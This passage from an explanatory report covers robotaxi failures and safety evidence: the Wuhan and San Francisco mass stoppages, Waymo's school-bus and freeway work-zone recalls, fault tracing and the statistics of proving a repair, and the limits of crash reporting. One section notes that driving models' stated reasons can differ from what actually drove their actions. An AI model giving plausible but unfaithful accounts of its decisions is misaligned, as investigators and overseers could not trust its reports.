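The first three accounts are compatible, and a lost cloud connection is a plausible explanation. The NOWnews story is second-hand and unconfirmed. If true, it would matter a great deal in deciding blame, since a command is a human decision and a lost connection may not be. But the engineering weakness would be similar, because in each version a problem in one central system could stop cars all over the city.

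An official from Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April that the public would learn the results of the investigation, and NOWnews expected a final report by the end of May. In September, FintecDaily found that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause or the details of its repairs, although its cars were back on some of the city's roads. The authorities do not appear to have published a finding either, so passengers returned to the service without knowing whether the failure could happen again.

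If the lost connection caused the Wuhan stoppage, hiring more remote staff would not have prevented it. The cars in San Francisco could reach remote staff but had to wait for them, whereas the cars in Wuhan would have stopped because they lost contact. To prevent this, a car would have to handle a lost connection by itself, as a draft Chinese standard would require.

### When stopping is dangerous

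The safety of a minimal risk condition depends on where the car stops, and the danger can increase when many cars try to reach that condition at once.

HK01 relays the account of a passenger named Lu, whose car stopped in the middle of an elevated road in Wuhan. Lorries passed fast on both sides. The SOS button did not connect, and calls from the screen in the back cut off. After nearly two hours the car drove itself to the hard shoulder, but Lu was still afraid to get out because there was nowhere to walk. The police and a driver from Apollo Go arrived at about 11 p.m. Another passenger got off an elevated road only because a traffic officer happened to pass, and still had to pay the fare.

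Singh reports that the doors could open, but getting out beside fast traffic was unsafe. According to iFeng, drivers also ran into the back of some of the stopped cars. Nobody was hurt, partly by luck.

Lu's car shows how the rule could be improved. It reached the shoulder with nobody at the wheel, so it had either kept or regained its ability to steer and detect traffic. If only the connection had failed, the car might have reached the shoulder two hours earlier. A car whose cameras have failed may have no better choice than to stop in its lane, while one that has only lost its network can often drive slowly to a safer place. A single rule for both problems is easy to write and test, but it endangers people on roads like this one.

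In San Francisco, stopped robotaxis endangered people who had never ordered one. The city's agencies say that firefighters first use hand signals to try to direct a robotaxi that is in their way. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may release the car to a firefighter, who drives it away. Each step delays firefighting. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved during the blackout, but the city's records show at least four such incidents.

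Smith has argued for four years that the SAE definition of a minimal risk condition should include only stops that are reasonably safe. Without that requirement, a company can classify a car as Level 4 even if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would have kept going. If a car regularly has to pause like this until a person helps, Smith thinks Level 3 is arguably the more accurate label. The argument depends on what the car does while it waits. A car that halts in the middle of a junction needs someone else to make it safe, unlike one that pulls into a side street and asks for help.

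### What had improved by the end of 2026

Waymo told the commission in January that it had made two changes aimed at the backlog. An alert now warns staff when requests about dead traffic signals suddenly increase, so that they can act sooner. Staff can also mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more information so that they send fewer requests. In the queue example, marking the area would move the cars from a request every 4 minutes back towards one every 8.

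At the hearing in March, the company apologised and described further changes, including more training for the people who answer the emergency hotline, a system for ranking urgent problems and better staffing for major incidents. It would not say how many people it had added. It also would not commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices directly into its software, which the fire department had asked for. On the night of the blackout, the city had sent two of these notices about the Chinatown fire before dispatchers called the hotline about the car in the way.

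The changes were sensible, but the next large failure had a different trigger. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. More than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the show, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026), and a line of them blocked a nearby connecting road. Some cars ran out of battery. Tow trucks could not get through the traffic, and CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that some removals took three to four hours. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor, who asked the state for new rules, also cited reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff had not worked as designed.

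Waymo's cars were not the only cause of the July 4th traffic jam in San Francisco. SFist's *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (2026) covers an email in which Uber, a competitor, blamed Waymo for blocking a few key roads. In Uber's own data, 66% of its drivers in the area were moving at 10 mph or less at 9 p.m. Human drivers were stuck too, but they could turn round, follow a police officer's directions or talk to the driver in front. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, has seen lines of robotaxis in which the first car "doesn't know what to do" and all the others stop behind it. One stopped car at the front can therefore hold up the whole line, even if the cars have no software fault in common.

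Progress was clearer during storms in November. On the morning of 18 November, Waymo was watching the weather and had reduced its fleet, but it kept carrying passengers. By the time it paused service at about 11 a.m., some cars had stopped on flooded streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). The mayor counted at least five. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that one passenger sat at a flooded junction for half an hour before remote staff got the car into the right-hand lane.

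Five days later, with another storm on the way, Waymo suspended service at 4 a.m., before the worst of the weather arrived. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the company had discussed the forecast with the city for several days. During the blackout, Waymo had suspended rides almost an hour after the backlog began, and the mayor had to ask by text message what its fleet was doing.

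Pausing service early works when there is a forecast, but an earthquake would come without warning and could knock out the mobile network while the cars were carrying passengers. Koopman called the blackout "just a shot across the bow" for that reason.

Pausing robotaxis also causes more disruption as the fleet grows. Smith told ABC7 that keeping them away from major events might work in the short term, but that a cleaner still has to get home in the middle of the night and an emergency-room technician still has to get to the hospital. If people like these come to depend on robotaxis, a pause that keeps the roads clear for ambulances could also prevent hospital staff from getting to work.

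## Why are faults hard to trace, and why do repairs fail?

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The company found a fault, corrected the software in every affected car by 17 November, and filed a recall in December. Nearly a year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the repair, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November.

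A vehicle may repeat a mistake even after a repair that did exactly what its engineers intended, because the same mistake can have several causes and correcting one leaves the others in place. Without a driver to question, it is also harder to find out which cause was responsible.

### From an incident to a new release

If a taxi driver passes a school bus, the company can ask why. The driver might say the bus seemed to be waiting for the taxi to get out of its way. That may be an excuse, but the company learns from it what the driver noticed and how they understood it. When a driverless car passes a school bus, engineers have to reconstruct this from data.

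Operators and regulators cannot trace a fault until they learn that something happened. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anybody has no damage, and if the car is empty, no passenger can report it. Waymo found the earliest event it later traced to the recalled fault by monitoring its cars in service. NHTSA's investigation, however, began with media reports, as the agency recorded in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

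Engineers then collect the car's logs, which hold sensor data and some of the software's intermediate results, such as the path it predicted for the bus. Logs are far more exact than a driver's memory for speed and position, but less helpful for things the software missed. If the software never recognised a flashing light as a signal, the log has no entry for a missed signal, and somebody has to spot the light in the camera images.

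Engineers then replay the recorded data through the same version of the software and look for the point where its results go wrong. In conventional software, they could often trace the error to a faulty line. But much of a modern ADS is learned: a training program adjusted millions of numbers until the results matched a large set of examples, and no single number causes the software to misjudge a bus. Engineers can often tell which component gave a bad result, but not why, or which other scenes would have the same effect.

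Replay becomes unreliable once the software does something different from what the car did that day. If the corrected car stays behind the bus, a recorded cyclist still rides as though it had moved off, and may pass straight through the car. Engineers therefore rebuild the scene in a simulator, where other road users can react. They can move the bus, add rain or hide the stop arm to see which changes bring the mistake back, although the results depend on how realistic the simulated people and vehicles are.

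Many faults appear only under an unusual combination of conditions. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions, but something then briefly hid the officer from view. A car could pass many tests of hand signals and many of hidden pedestrians without meeting the two together. If a fault needs five independent conditions, each present in a tenth of encounters, it will appear about once in 100,000 encounters. A large enough fleet could meet that combination every month, even though a single driver might never meet it in a whole career.

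Once engineers know the cause of a fault, they can write an explicit rule or retrain the learned component with more examples of the difficult scene. A rule is easier to inspect, but it can conflict with other rules. Retraining can alter the car's behaviour in scenes unrelated to the fault. Engineers look for these side effects with regression tests, which run the new software through a library of old situations and compare the results. The tests miss side effects that appear only in situations outside the library.

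A company then usually updates a few cars before the rest, so that a bad release does less harm. The fleet runs two versions in the meantime, and nobody can interpret an incident without knowing which one the car was running. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about the school buses, asks for the exact version in each case.

Remote assistance makes faults harder to trace because replaying the recorded data can't reproduce an agent's decision. In Austin in January 2026, an agent's wrong answer sent a car past a school bus. Replaying the data would produce the same question, but another agent might answer it correctly. Engineers would have to decide whether to change the wording of the question, the agent's screen, the training or the way the software uses the answer, and they would need people to test most of these changes. In its letter, NHTSA asks for video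 of all remote assistance in each incident, so its investigators expected that people might be part of the explanation.

### The school-bus repair

Waymo's cars have features that keep them from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, the company released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Waymo's recall filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains how the two interacted. After a car stopped or began to stop for a school bus, the software would calculate that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on to clear the path.

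Letting a bus through is normally good driving. The features had been in earlier releases but caused this behaviour only after the predictions changed. An engineer who reviewed only the new prediction method could easily have missed the problem, because nobody had changed the rules about school buses.

The dates below come from the recall filing, NHTSA, the NTSB and the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*.

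| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the new software, which reaches most of the fleet in mid-September |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then drives on, in the first known case of the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule |
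| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all the affected cars |
| 1 December | Austin's school district publishes videos after its 20th citation of the school year |
| 10 December | Waymo files recall 25E-084, covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Waymo cars are involved in two more school-bus incidents in Austin |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens its query into the repair, RQ26006 |

Waymo decided on a fix less than six weeks after the first known event. It installed the fix everywhere in less than three more weeks, and had finished by the time it filed the recall. A recall of privately owned cars can take far longer if the owners have to visit a garage.

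The recalled fault was probably only one of several. In the Georgia incident that prompted NHTSA's investigation, a car came out of a side street, passed in front of a bus and turned left around it while children were getting off. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* gives Waymo's explanation that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle. By that account, the problem in Georgia was what the car could see, whereas the recall concerned a car that had already responded to the bus, and the January error was a wrong answer from a person.

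The citation counts also suggest more than one cause. Waymo attributes 12 citations to the recalled fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had issued 20 by the start of December. If both counts are right, at least eight of Austin's citations had another cause or were issued too late to be on Waymo's list.

Before the recall, the school district complained that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required", according to Government Technology. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the district listed at least five violations after Waymo had told it about a fix. However, the district's letter dates from November, so some of the cars involved may not yet have had the final update.

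In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says the updates made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. This could well be true, since human drivers often pass school buses illegally, and Waymo's Safety Board considered how often they do so before it decided on the recall. But the recall filing includes no rate of illegal passing for either the cars or human drivers. In its letter, NHTSA asks how many times each car has met a stopped school bus, a figure needed to calculate the cars' rate.

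### What does the new inquiry show?

NHTSA opened RQ26006 to assess whether the December recall was adequate and to find the causes of the later incidents. According to its notice, "a majority of the incidents occurred after the November 17, 2025 remedy date". This is strong evidence that the repair did not end the behaviour, though it may have had some effect.

The period after the repair was much longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cars passed 27 buses in the nine weeks before the fix was complete and 40 in the 50 weeks after it. Most of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate fell from 3 to 0.8. School holidays, when fewer buses run, would make the improvement smaller than it looks. To judge the repair, NHTSA needs the number of encounters in each period and the cause of each failure.

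Waymo responded that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging, and later updates may have dealt with causes that the first one missed. But a citation requires somebody to see or film the car and report it. Waymo found the first known case of the recalled fault through its own monitoring, and that case led to no citation. The number of events this monitoring has found since March would be better evidence.

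### The freeway repair

Failures in freeway work zones followed a similar pattern, but came in three rounds within seven months. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed by Waymo, describes the first two. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned about closures and responded to them.

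On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. Unlike the Phoenix cars, which had missed signs at the ramps, these cars were already on the freeway and entered the closed lane from the one beside it, so better information about closed ramps might not have stopped them. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

Passengers could describe what happened but not explain it. Elliot Slade told CBS News (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*) that on a ride with his fiancée that month, the car sped up despite construction signs and flashing lights, and the police chased it. A driver could have told the couple and the police why the car sped up. Waymo's filing gives two possible reasons for the May incidents: the software had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards,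 "and/or" it had failed to recognise the work zone.

These reasons call for different repairs. If the car does not recognise a row of cones as a closure, it needs better perception. If it recognises the closure but enters to avoid something else, engineers have to change its priorities. The school-bus fault also came from priorities, because the software gave too much weight to clearing the way for a bus. Conflicts between goals are hard to test exhaustively because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of goals. Ten goals form 45 pairs, and 20 goals form 190.

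Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June. The first version published by NHTSA, dated 17 June, covers 3,871 vehicles and promises details once the remedy is in place. The amended version of 2 July lists the changes:

- better recognition of freeway work zones;
- higher priority for work zones over other hazards;
- lower speed when the car may be in one;
- a better response to emergency vehicles there;
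- better identification of planned works;
- more scope for remote assistance if a car does get in.

Changing all this at once makes sense when road workers are in danger, but nobody can then tell from the fleet's record alone which change helped or, if the problem comes back, which one failed.

Waymo's cars began returning to the freeways on 25 June, four days before the company finished updating the fleet. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July and reports that the company expanded its California service area in August. Austin got freeway rides in September.

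In the third round, Waymo cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing the traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. The state's motor-vehicle department noted that the latest work-zone incident came "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to WOKV's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

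Waymo replied that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions and that it was pausing freeway driving in its other markets to evaluate its performance. In June, it had stressed that it restricted freeway driving voluntarily and told regulators itself, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles, in which it attributed the closed-lane problem to unusual circumstances. At the end of November, it was still working on a remedy, and its cars remained off the freeways.

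Keeping the cars off freeways is the only repair certain to keep them out of freeway work zones, but it does not improve the software. The company had used the same approach twice in the spring, and each time the problem recurred after the cars returned.

The June repair was not good enough for road workers, who need cars to stay out of closed lanes whatever the cause. It is still too early to say whether it fixed the fault it was meant to fix. The later incidents might come from a different cause, from a newer release that undid part of the repair, or from road layouts that were new to the cars. More freeway driving could also produce more incidents even if each trip had become safer.

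### How many faultless encounters would prove a repair?

Suppose engineers think they have fixed a fault and want to show that it now happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters with school buses. How many encounters in a row without a failure would be enough?

If the chance of failure in each encounter is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* encounters without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is small, this is very close to e^(−*np*). For 95% confidence, a faultless run should be so long that it would happen only 5% of the time if the failure rate were still at the limit. Since e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, *np* has to be about 3. This is the statisticians' rule of three:

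*n* ≈ 3 / *p*

Proving a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters without a failure. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 encounters.

A company can have good evidence that a repair helped long before it has good evidence that the fault is rare. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reports that Waymo's cars in Austin averaged 1.5 violations a week up to 20 November 2025. If we assume that they met 300 stopped school buses a week, their failure rate was 1 in 200. After the fix, two weeks without a failure (600 encounters) would show that the rate had fallen below that level. Showing that it was below 1 in 10,000 would take 100 school weeks without a failure, or nearly three school years.

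The calculation also depends on assumptions that driverless fleets regularly break.

A company may replace its software before any one version has met enough stopped school buses to test it. Suppose the test needs 30,000 encounters and the national fleet meets 1,000 stopped buses every school day, so the test takes six weeks. If the company releases new software every four weeks, no version reaches the total. The company could count results from earlier versions if it knew that the new release did not affect behaviour around buses. But engineers can't assume this just because they left the school-bus rules alone. The August 2025 release caused the school-bus fault through a change to predictions about other road users.

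A failure rate measured in testing is only reliable later if conditions stay the same. For example, a fault might cause a failure in 1 of every 500 encounters in the dark and none in daylight. If only 1% of encounters in May happen in the dark, a test of 30,000 encounters includes just 300 dark ones and has about a 55% chance of showing no failures. A claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters fail would be true in May, when the overall rate is 1 in 50,000. If 20% of encounters happen in the dark by December, the rate rises to 1 in 2,500, four times the claimed limit, even though the software is the same.

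A driverless car's encounters are not always independent tests. A robotaxi that passes the same bus stop every morning repeats much the same test. Failures can also cluster. Seven cars entered Bay Area work zones on a single day in May, and if they all met the same closure, that day was closer to one test than to seven. Thousands of successful trips past one well-marked work zone would be weak evidence of how the cars would handle the next one.

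**Somebody notices every failure.** If monitoring catches only half of them, the company needs 60,000 encounters without a detected failure instead of 30,000.

Simulation can provide millions of encounters overnight, and it is the only practical way to repeat a rare combination many times. But it measures the failure rate only for the mix of scenes engineers put into it. If nobody thought to include an officer who disappears from view, a million simulated junctions will not reveal a fault in how the vehicle responds.

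### Can the software explain itself?

In its letter, NHTSA asks Waymo for material to use in place of a driver's account. For each incident, Waymo must provide video combined with the car's planned path and its predictions of other road users' movements, along with a brief explanation of the decision. If the behaviour is "not fully interpretable" from the video, Waymo must add views of whatever else influenced it.

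This works best when the software has separate parts for seeing, predicting and planning. Waymo could describe the school-bus fault in a paragraph because the prediction and the reaction to it were distinct. An end-to-end driving model is a single learned system that turns sensor data into a path or into steering and braking, so it may contain no separate prediction about the bus to inspect.

Some researchers train such models to give reasons in words. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chipmaker Nvidia, describes a model that writes a short account of the scene and its causes before producing a path. On difficult cases, it planned up to 12% more accurately than a version that produced only a path. Further training improved the quality of the reasoning by 45%, as scored by another AI model, and the consistency between the reasoning and the path by 37%.

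These gains are useful, and the work on consistency addresses a real problem, because a model's description of its action can differ from what it does. But a description that matches the action may still give the wrong reason for it. A model might output "stopping for the school bus" when it was only copying the car in front, just as the wolf detector gave right answers by detecting snow.

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of a similar weakness. The study put more than 20,000 driving questions to 12 vision-language models, which take in pictures and answer in words, using clear images, images damaged in various ways, and no images at all. The models often gave plausible answers from general knowledge or hints in the question, especially when the picture was poor or missing. They were answering questions about driving, not operating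 robotaxis, but the result shows a serious risk in using a model's explanation as evidence, because an investigator could receive a sensible account of a junction from a model that had hardly used the picture.

Even an accurate explanation of the car's behaviour would give investigators only part of what they need. In the school-bus case, a message such as "moving forward to let the bus pass" would have helped engineers find the right feature on the first day. They still would not have known how often the car would make the same mistake, whether a different bus or a wider road would prevent it, or whether the November update had removed the cause. To find out, investigators would have to rerun the software with the bus moved, the stop arm hidden or the road widened, and see whether the car still drove on.

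## How can outsiders tell whether a driverless fleet is safe?

Outsiders have good evidence that Waymo's cars hurt fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do. They can't tell whether the same is true of any other American robotaxi company, because the others publish too little about how far their cars drive. No company's record allows a fair comparison with human drivers on the problems that fire crews and school districts complain about.

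### What companies have to report

The main public record comes from a federal rule, NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required named companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was driving at the time or up to 30 seconds before. Under the current rules, set out in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, leads to a tow, or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report, but only if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved, or the robotaxi struck another vehicle or object.

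These limits date from June 2025. Before then, companies had to report almost any contact, and one reported a car that had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. The new rule saves time but makes reports hard to compare across years, since a drop after June 2025 may only reflect the higher threshold. Companies must also still report when a robotaxi scratches another vehicle's bumper, but not when another driver scratches the robotaxi's. Robotaxis will therefore appear to be the striking vehicle in a larger share of reported collisions, even if they drive as before.

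Before April 2026, California required companies to send crash reports to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) while they were testing, but not once they had a permit for full service, although companies sent them anyway. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the DMV learned of stranded robotaxis only from social media and the news. Since April 2026, companies with either permit must report crashes, miles driven, system failures and cars that get stuck in traffic lanes. They would still have to report crashes to the state even if the federal government dropped its own requirement.

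Companies also publish figures voluntarily. Waymo posts its driverless miles by city, the federal reports it counted and the human crash rates it used for comparison, so anyone can check its calculations. It is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes this mileage voluntarily, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

### Crashes without miles

To compare the safety of two fleets, outsiders need to know how many miles each has driven as well as how many crashes it has had. If one company reports 50 crashes in 50 million miles and another reports 10 in 2 million, the second has fewer crashes but crashes five times as often per mile.

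In April 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, asked NHTSA to require mileage reports in a standard form. The agency declined in May. It said its crash-reporting order was an early-warning system for defects, not meant to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that it could ask for mileage during an investigation. That reasoning makes sense for finding defects, since a single crash can reveal one. But the order also produces the only national record of robotaxi crashes, and operators presumably know how far their cars have driven, so reporting it would probably take little extra work.

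Fung, Kilander and Shannon (2026) go further in *Building Trust Through Transparency*, proposing a public dashboard that compares driverless fleets' crash rates with those of human drivers, and a more detailed database for researchers. Waymo supports IIHS's call for better reporting, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026).

Even with Waymo's miles, the federal file needs a lot of work before anyone can use it. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study, went through these steps:

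1. They started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents.
2. They dropped about a quarter of these because the incident was not a real crash, did not happen on a public road, or happened while a person was driving.
3. They read the written accounts of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police. The answer was yes or maybe for 159.
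4. Of those, 64 involved a Waymo car with no driver.

The third step requires judgement, and the written accounts come from the companies. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify crashes from these accounts and compared the results with the coded parts of the same reports. In 26 crashes, the contact points showed that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Jang concludes that the model's classifications reflected the companies' framing. The accounts also leave out facts. In at least 20 of 112 crashes with an airbag deployment, the account never mentioned the airbag.

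The coded parts can mislead too. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, while the other party's vehicle was towed in 159. This is odd, because automated cars are usually stationary when they are hit. Jang attributes the gap to companies collecting any car that can't resume driving itself, however slight the damage. If every tow counts as a sign of a serious crash, reversing crashes make up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. No serious reversing crashes remain if only tows of the other vehicle count.

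### How much less often Waymo's cars crash

The 64 crashes in Teoh and colleagues' study happened over about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval roughly 60% to 75%). Its rate of crashes that injured somebody was 81% lower.

The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), comes from Waymo's own researchers and covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The table compares its injury crash counts with the number that average human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance. The intervals are calculated from the counts and account only for chance, not for errors in the human benchmark.

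| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–100% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% | 69–91% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
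| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% | 37–73% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

Human drivers cause many junction crashes by running red lights or misjudging gaps, and many single-vehicle crashes by speeding or falling asleep. It is plausible that a computer would nearly eliminate both. Rear-end crashes fell least because a driverless car can do less about a driver behind it who is looking at a phone.

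If junction crashes almost disappear, rear-end crashes will be a larger share of what remains, even though they have become rarer too. This explains the figures cited by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, the lobby group that criticised the Zoox exemption. It complained that about 80% of Waymo's crashes are rear-end impacts, compared with about 30% for human drivers (Hawkins, 2026, *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*).

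Teoh and colleagues found only two two-vehicle crashes in which a Waymo car ran into the car in front, a rate 91% lower than that of human drivers. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did with human-driven cars, but the interval for that figure runs from 65% less often to 3% more often. A car that brakes hard for no good reason can cause a crash from behind. NHTSA investigated Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, for this kind of braking and closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall.

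### Does the comparison hold up?

All of these studies depend on Waymo to some extent. Waymo researchers wrote the peer-reviewed comparison. IIHS is a separate organisation, but it used Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions. Waymo's safety page also quotes IIHS's chief research officer under the heading "Safety Research Partners". Still, hiding injury crashes on a large scale would be hard, because the people in the other vehicles, the police and the insurers would know about them.

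Insurance claims are a useful check because the other party files them. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million driverless miles with those against human drivers. Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Compared with drivers of newer cars (model years 2018 to 2021), the reductions were 86% and 90%, so modern safety equipment explains little of the difference.

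Critics of the benchmark have a better case, because the average human driver is sometimes drunk, exhausted or texting. Teoh and colleagues point out that doing better than this average does not make a fleet "safe". The average is the right benchmark for a city that wants to know how robotaxis will affect safety on its streets, but it is too easy for a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful taxi driver. According to Waymo, there are no public figures on taxi drivers' crashes and mileage. Nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive either, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for that kind of driving.

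Waymo also raises the figures for human drivers because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

The choice of roads affects the benchmark more. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and IIHS's is 1.27. Part of the gap comes from the correction for unreported crashes, but most of the rest is probably due to geography. IIHS took the average for the whole urbanised area, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, although it relies on a model of how risk varies across the city. The cars do well on either measure, with 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco by Waymo's figures and 76% fewer by IIHS's.

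Neither study removes all the differences between the Waymo and human crashes it compares. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slower roads usually mean milder injuries. But 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, and human drivers crash more late at night. Both studies leave out freeways, so they offer no evidence about the roads where Waymo's cars kept driving into work zones.

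An empty car also has nobody inside to injure, and 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty. Jang found that somebody was injured in 14% of crashes with an empty driverless car, 44% of those with an occupied one and 66% of human drivers' crashes. Occupancy therefore explains roughly two-fifths of the difference in how often a crash hurts somebody. But it can't explain most of Waymo's advantage, because crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82%, and Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anybody is in the car.

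Empty driving also matters because it adds traffic. If half of a robotaxi's miles are empty, roughly as in California, it drives two miles for every mile it carries someone. At 18% of the human injury-crash rate per mile, its rate per passenger-carrying mile would be 36% of the human rate, still 64% lower than that of a private car making the same trip with no empty driving.

### How many miles before anyone can compare deaths?

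Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one every 45 million miles. Over Waymo's 50 million miles, average drivers would have been in about one. Waymo's cars were in none, but average drivers would also have been in none about a third of the time.

By the rule of three, a fleet with no fatal crashes would need to drive about 136 million miles to show that it does better than average. With two fatal crashes, it would need about 285 million, slightly more than Waymo had driven by June 2026. These figures include fatal crashes caused by others, so if a speeding driver hits a waiting robotaxi and someone dies, the requirement can rise by millions of miles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test deaths separately.

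The study combines deaths with serious injuries. Its figures imply that the driverless fleet had 3 such crashes where average drivers would have had about 58. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction is between 85% and 99%. This is strong evidence that the fleet has fewer serious crashes, and it makes fewer deaths likely, but new software could still introduce a rare, deadly fault that didn't show up in these three crashes.

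### What a crash rate leaves out

The federal order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. This excludes cases where a robotaxi passes a school bus without touching anybody or delays an ambulance without hitting anything. Hawkins describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, and notes that such events rarely appear in the federal data. NHTSA has refused to add near misses to the order because of the extra work for companies. Outsiders also don't learn how often remote staff intervene.

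California's new reports on stuck cars are an improvement. A company must state how long the car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, whether it was on rail tracks and whether several of its cars got stuck at once. But the rule covers only cars that somebody has to retrieve or drive away, so a car that held up a bus for 40 minutes and then moved by itself would not count. On a plain reading, Waymo would have had to report only about 60 of its 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco blackout, because in the rest the car eventually drove off by itself.

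Mass failures are also too rare for any rate per mile to capture. Doubling a fleet lets a company collect miles twice as fast, but it doesn't make blackouts more frequent. Waymo's 271 million miles include a vast number of junctions and very few citywide emergencies, so they are good evidence of how its cars will handle junctions next week but little evidence of how they will handle the next earthquake.

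A fair comparison would also need figures for human drivers. They too pass school buses illegally and double-park in front of fire stations, but no agency counts how often they do it per mile. Without those figures, the public can find out whether robotaxis cause these problems but cannot tell if they do so more often than the drivers they replace.

### The Cruise crash

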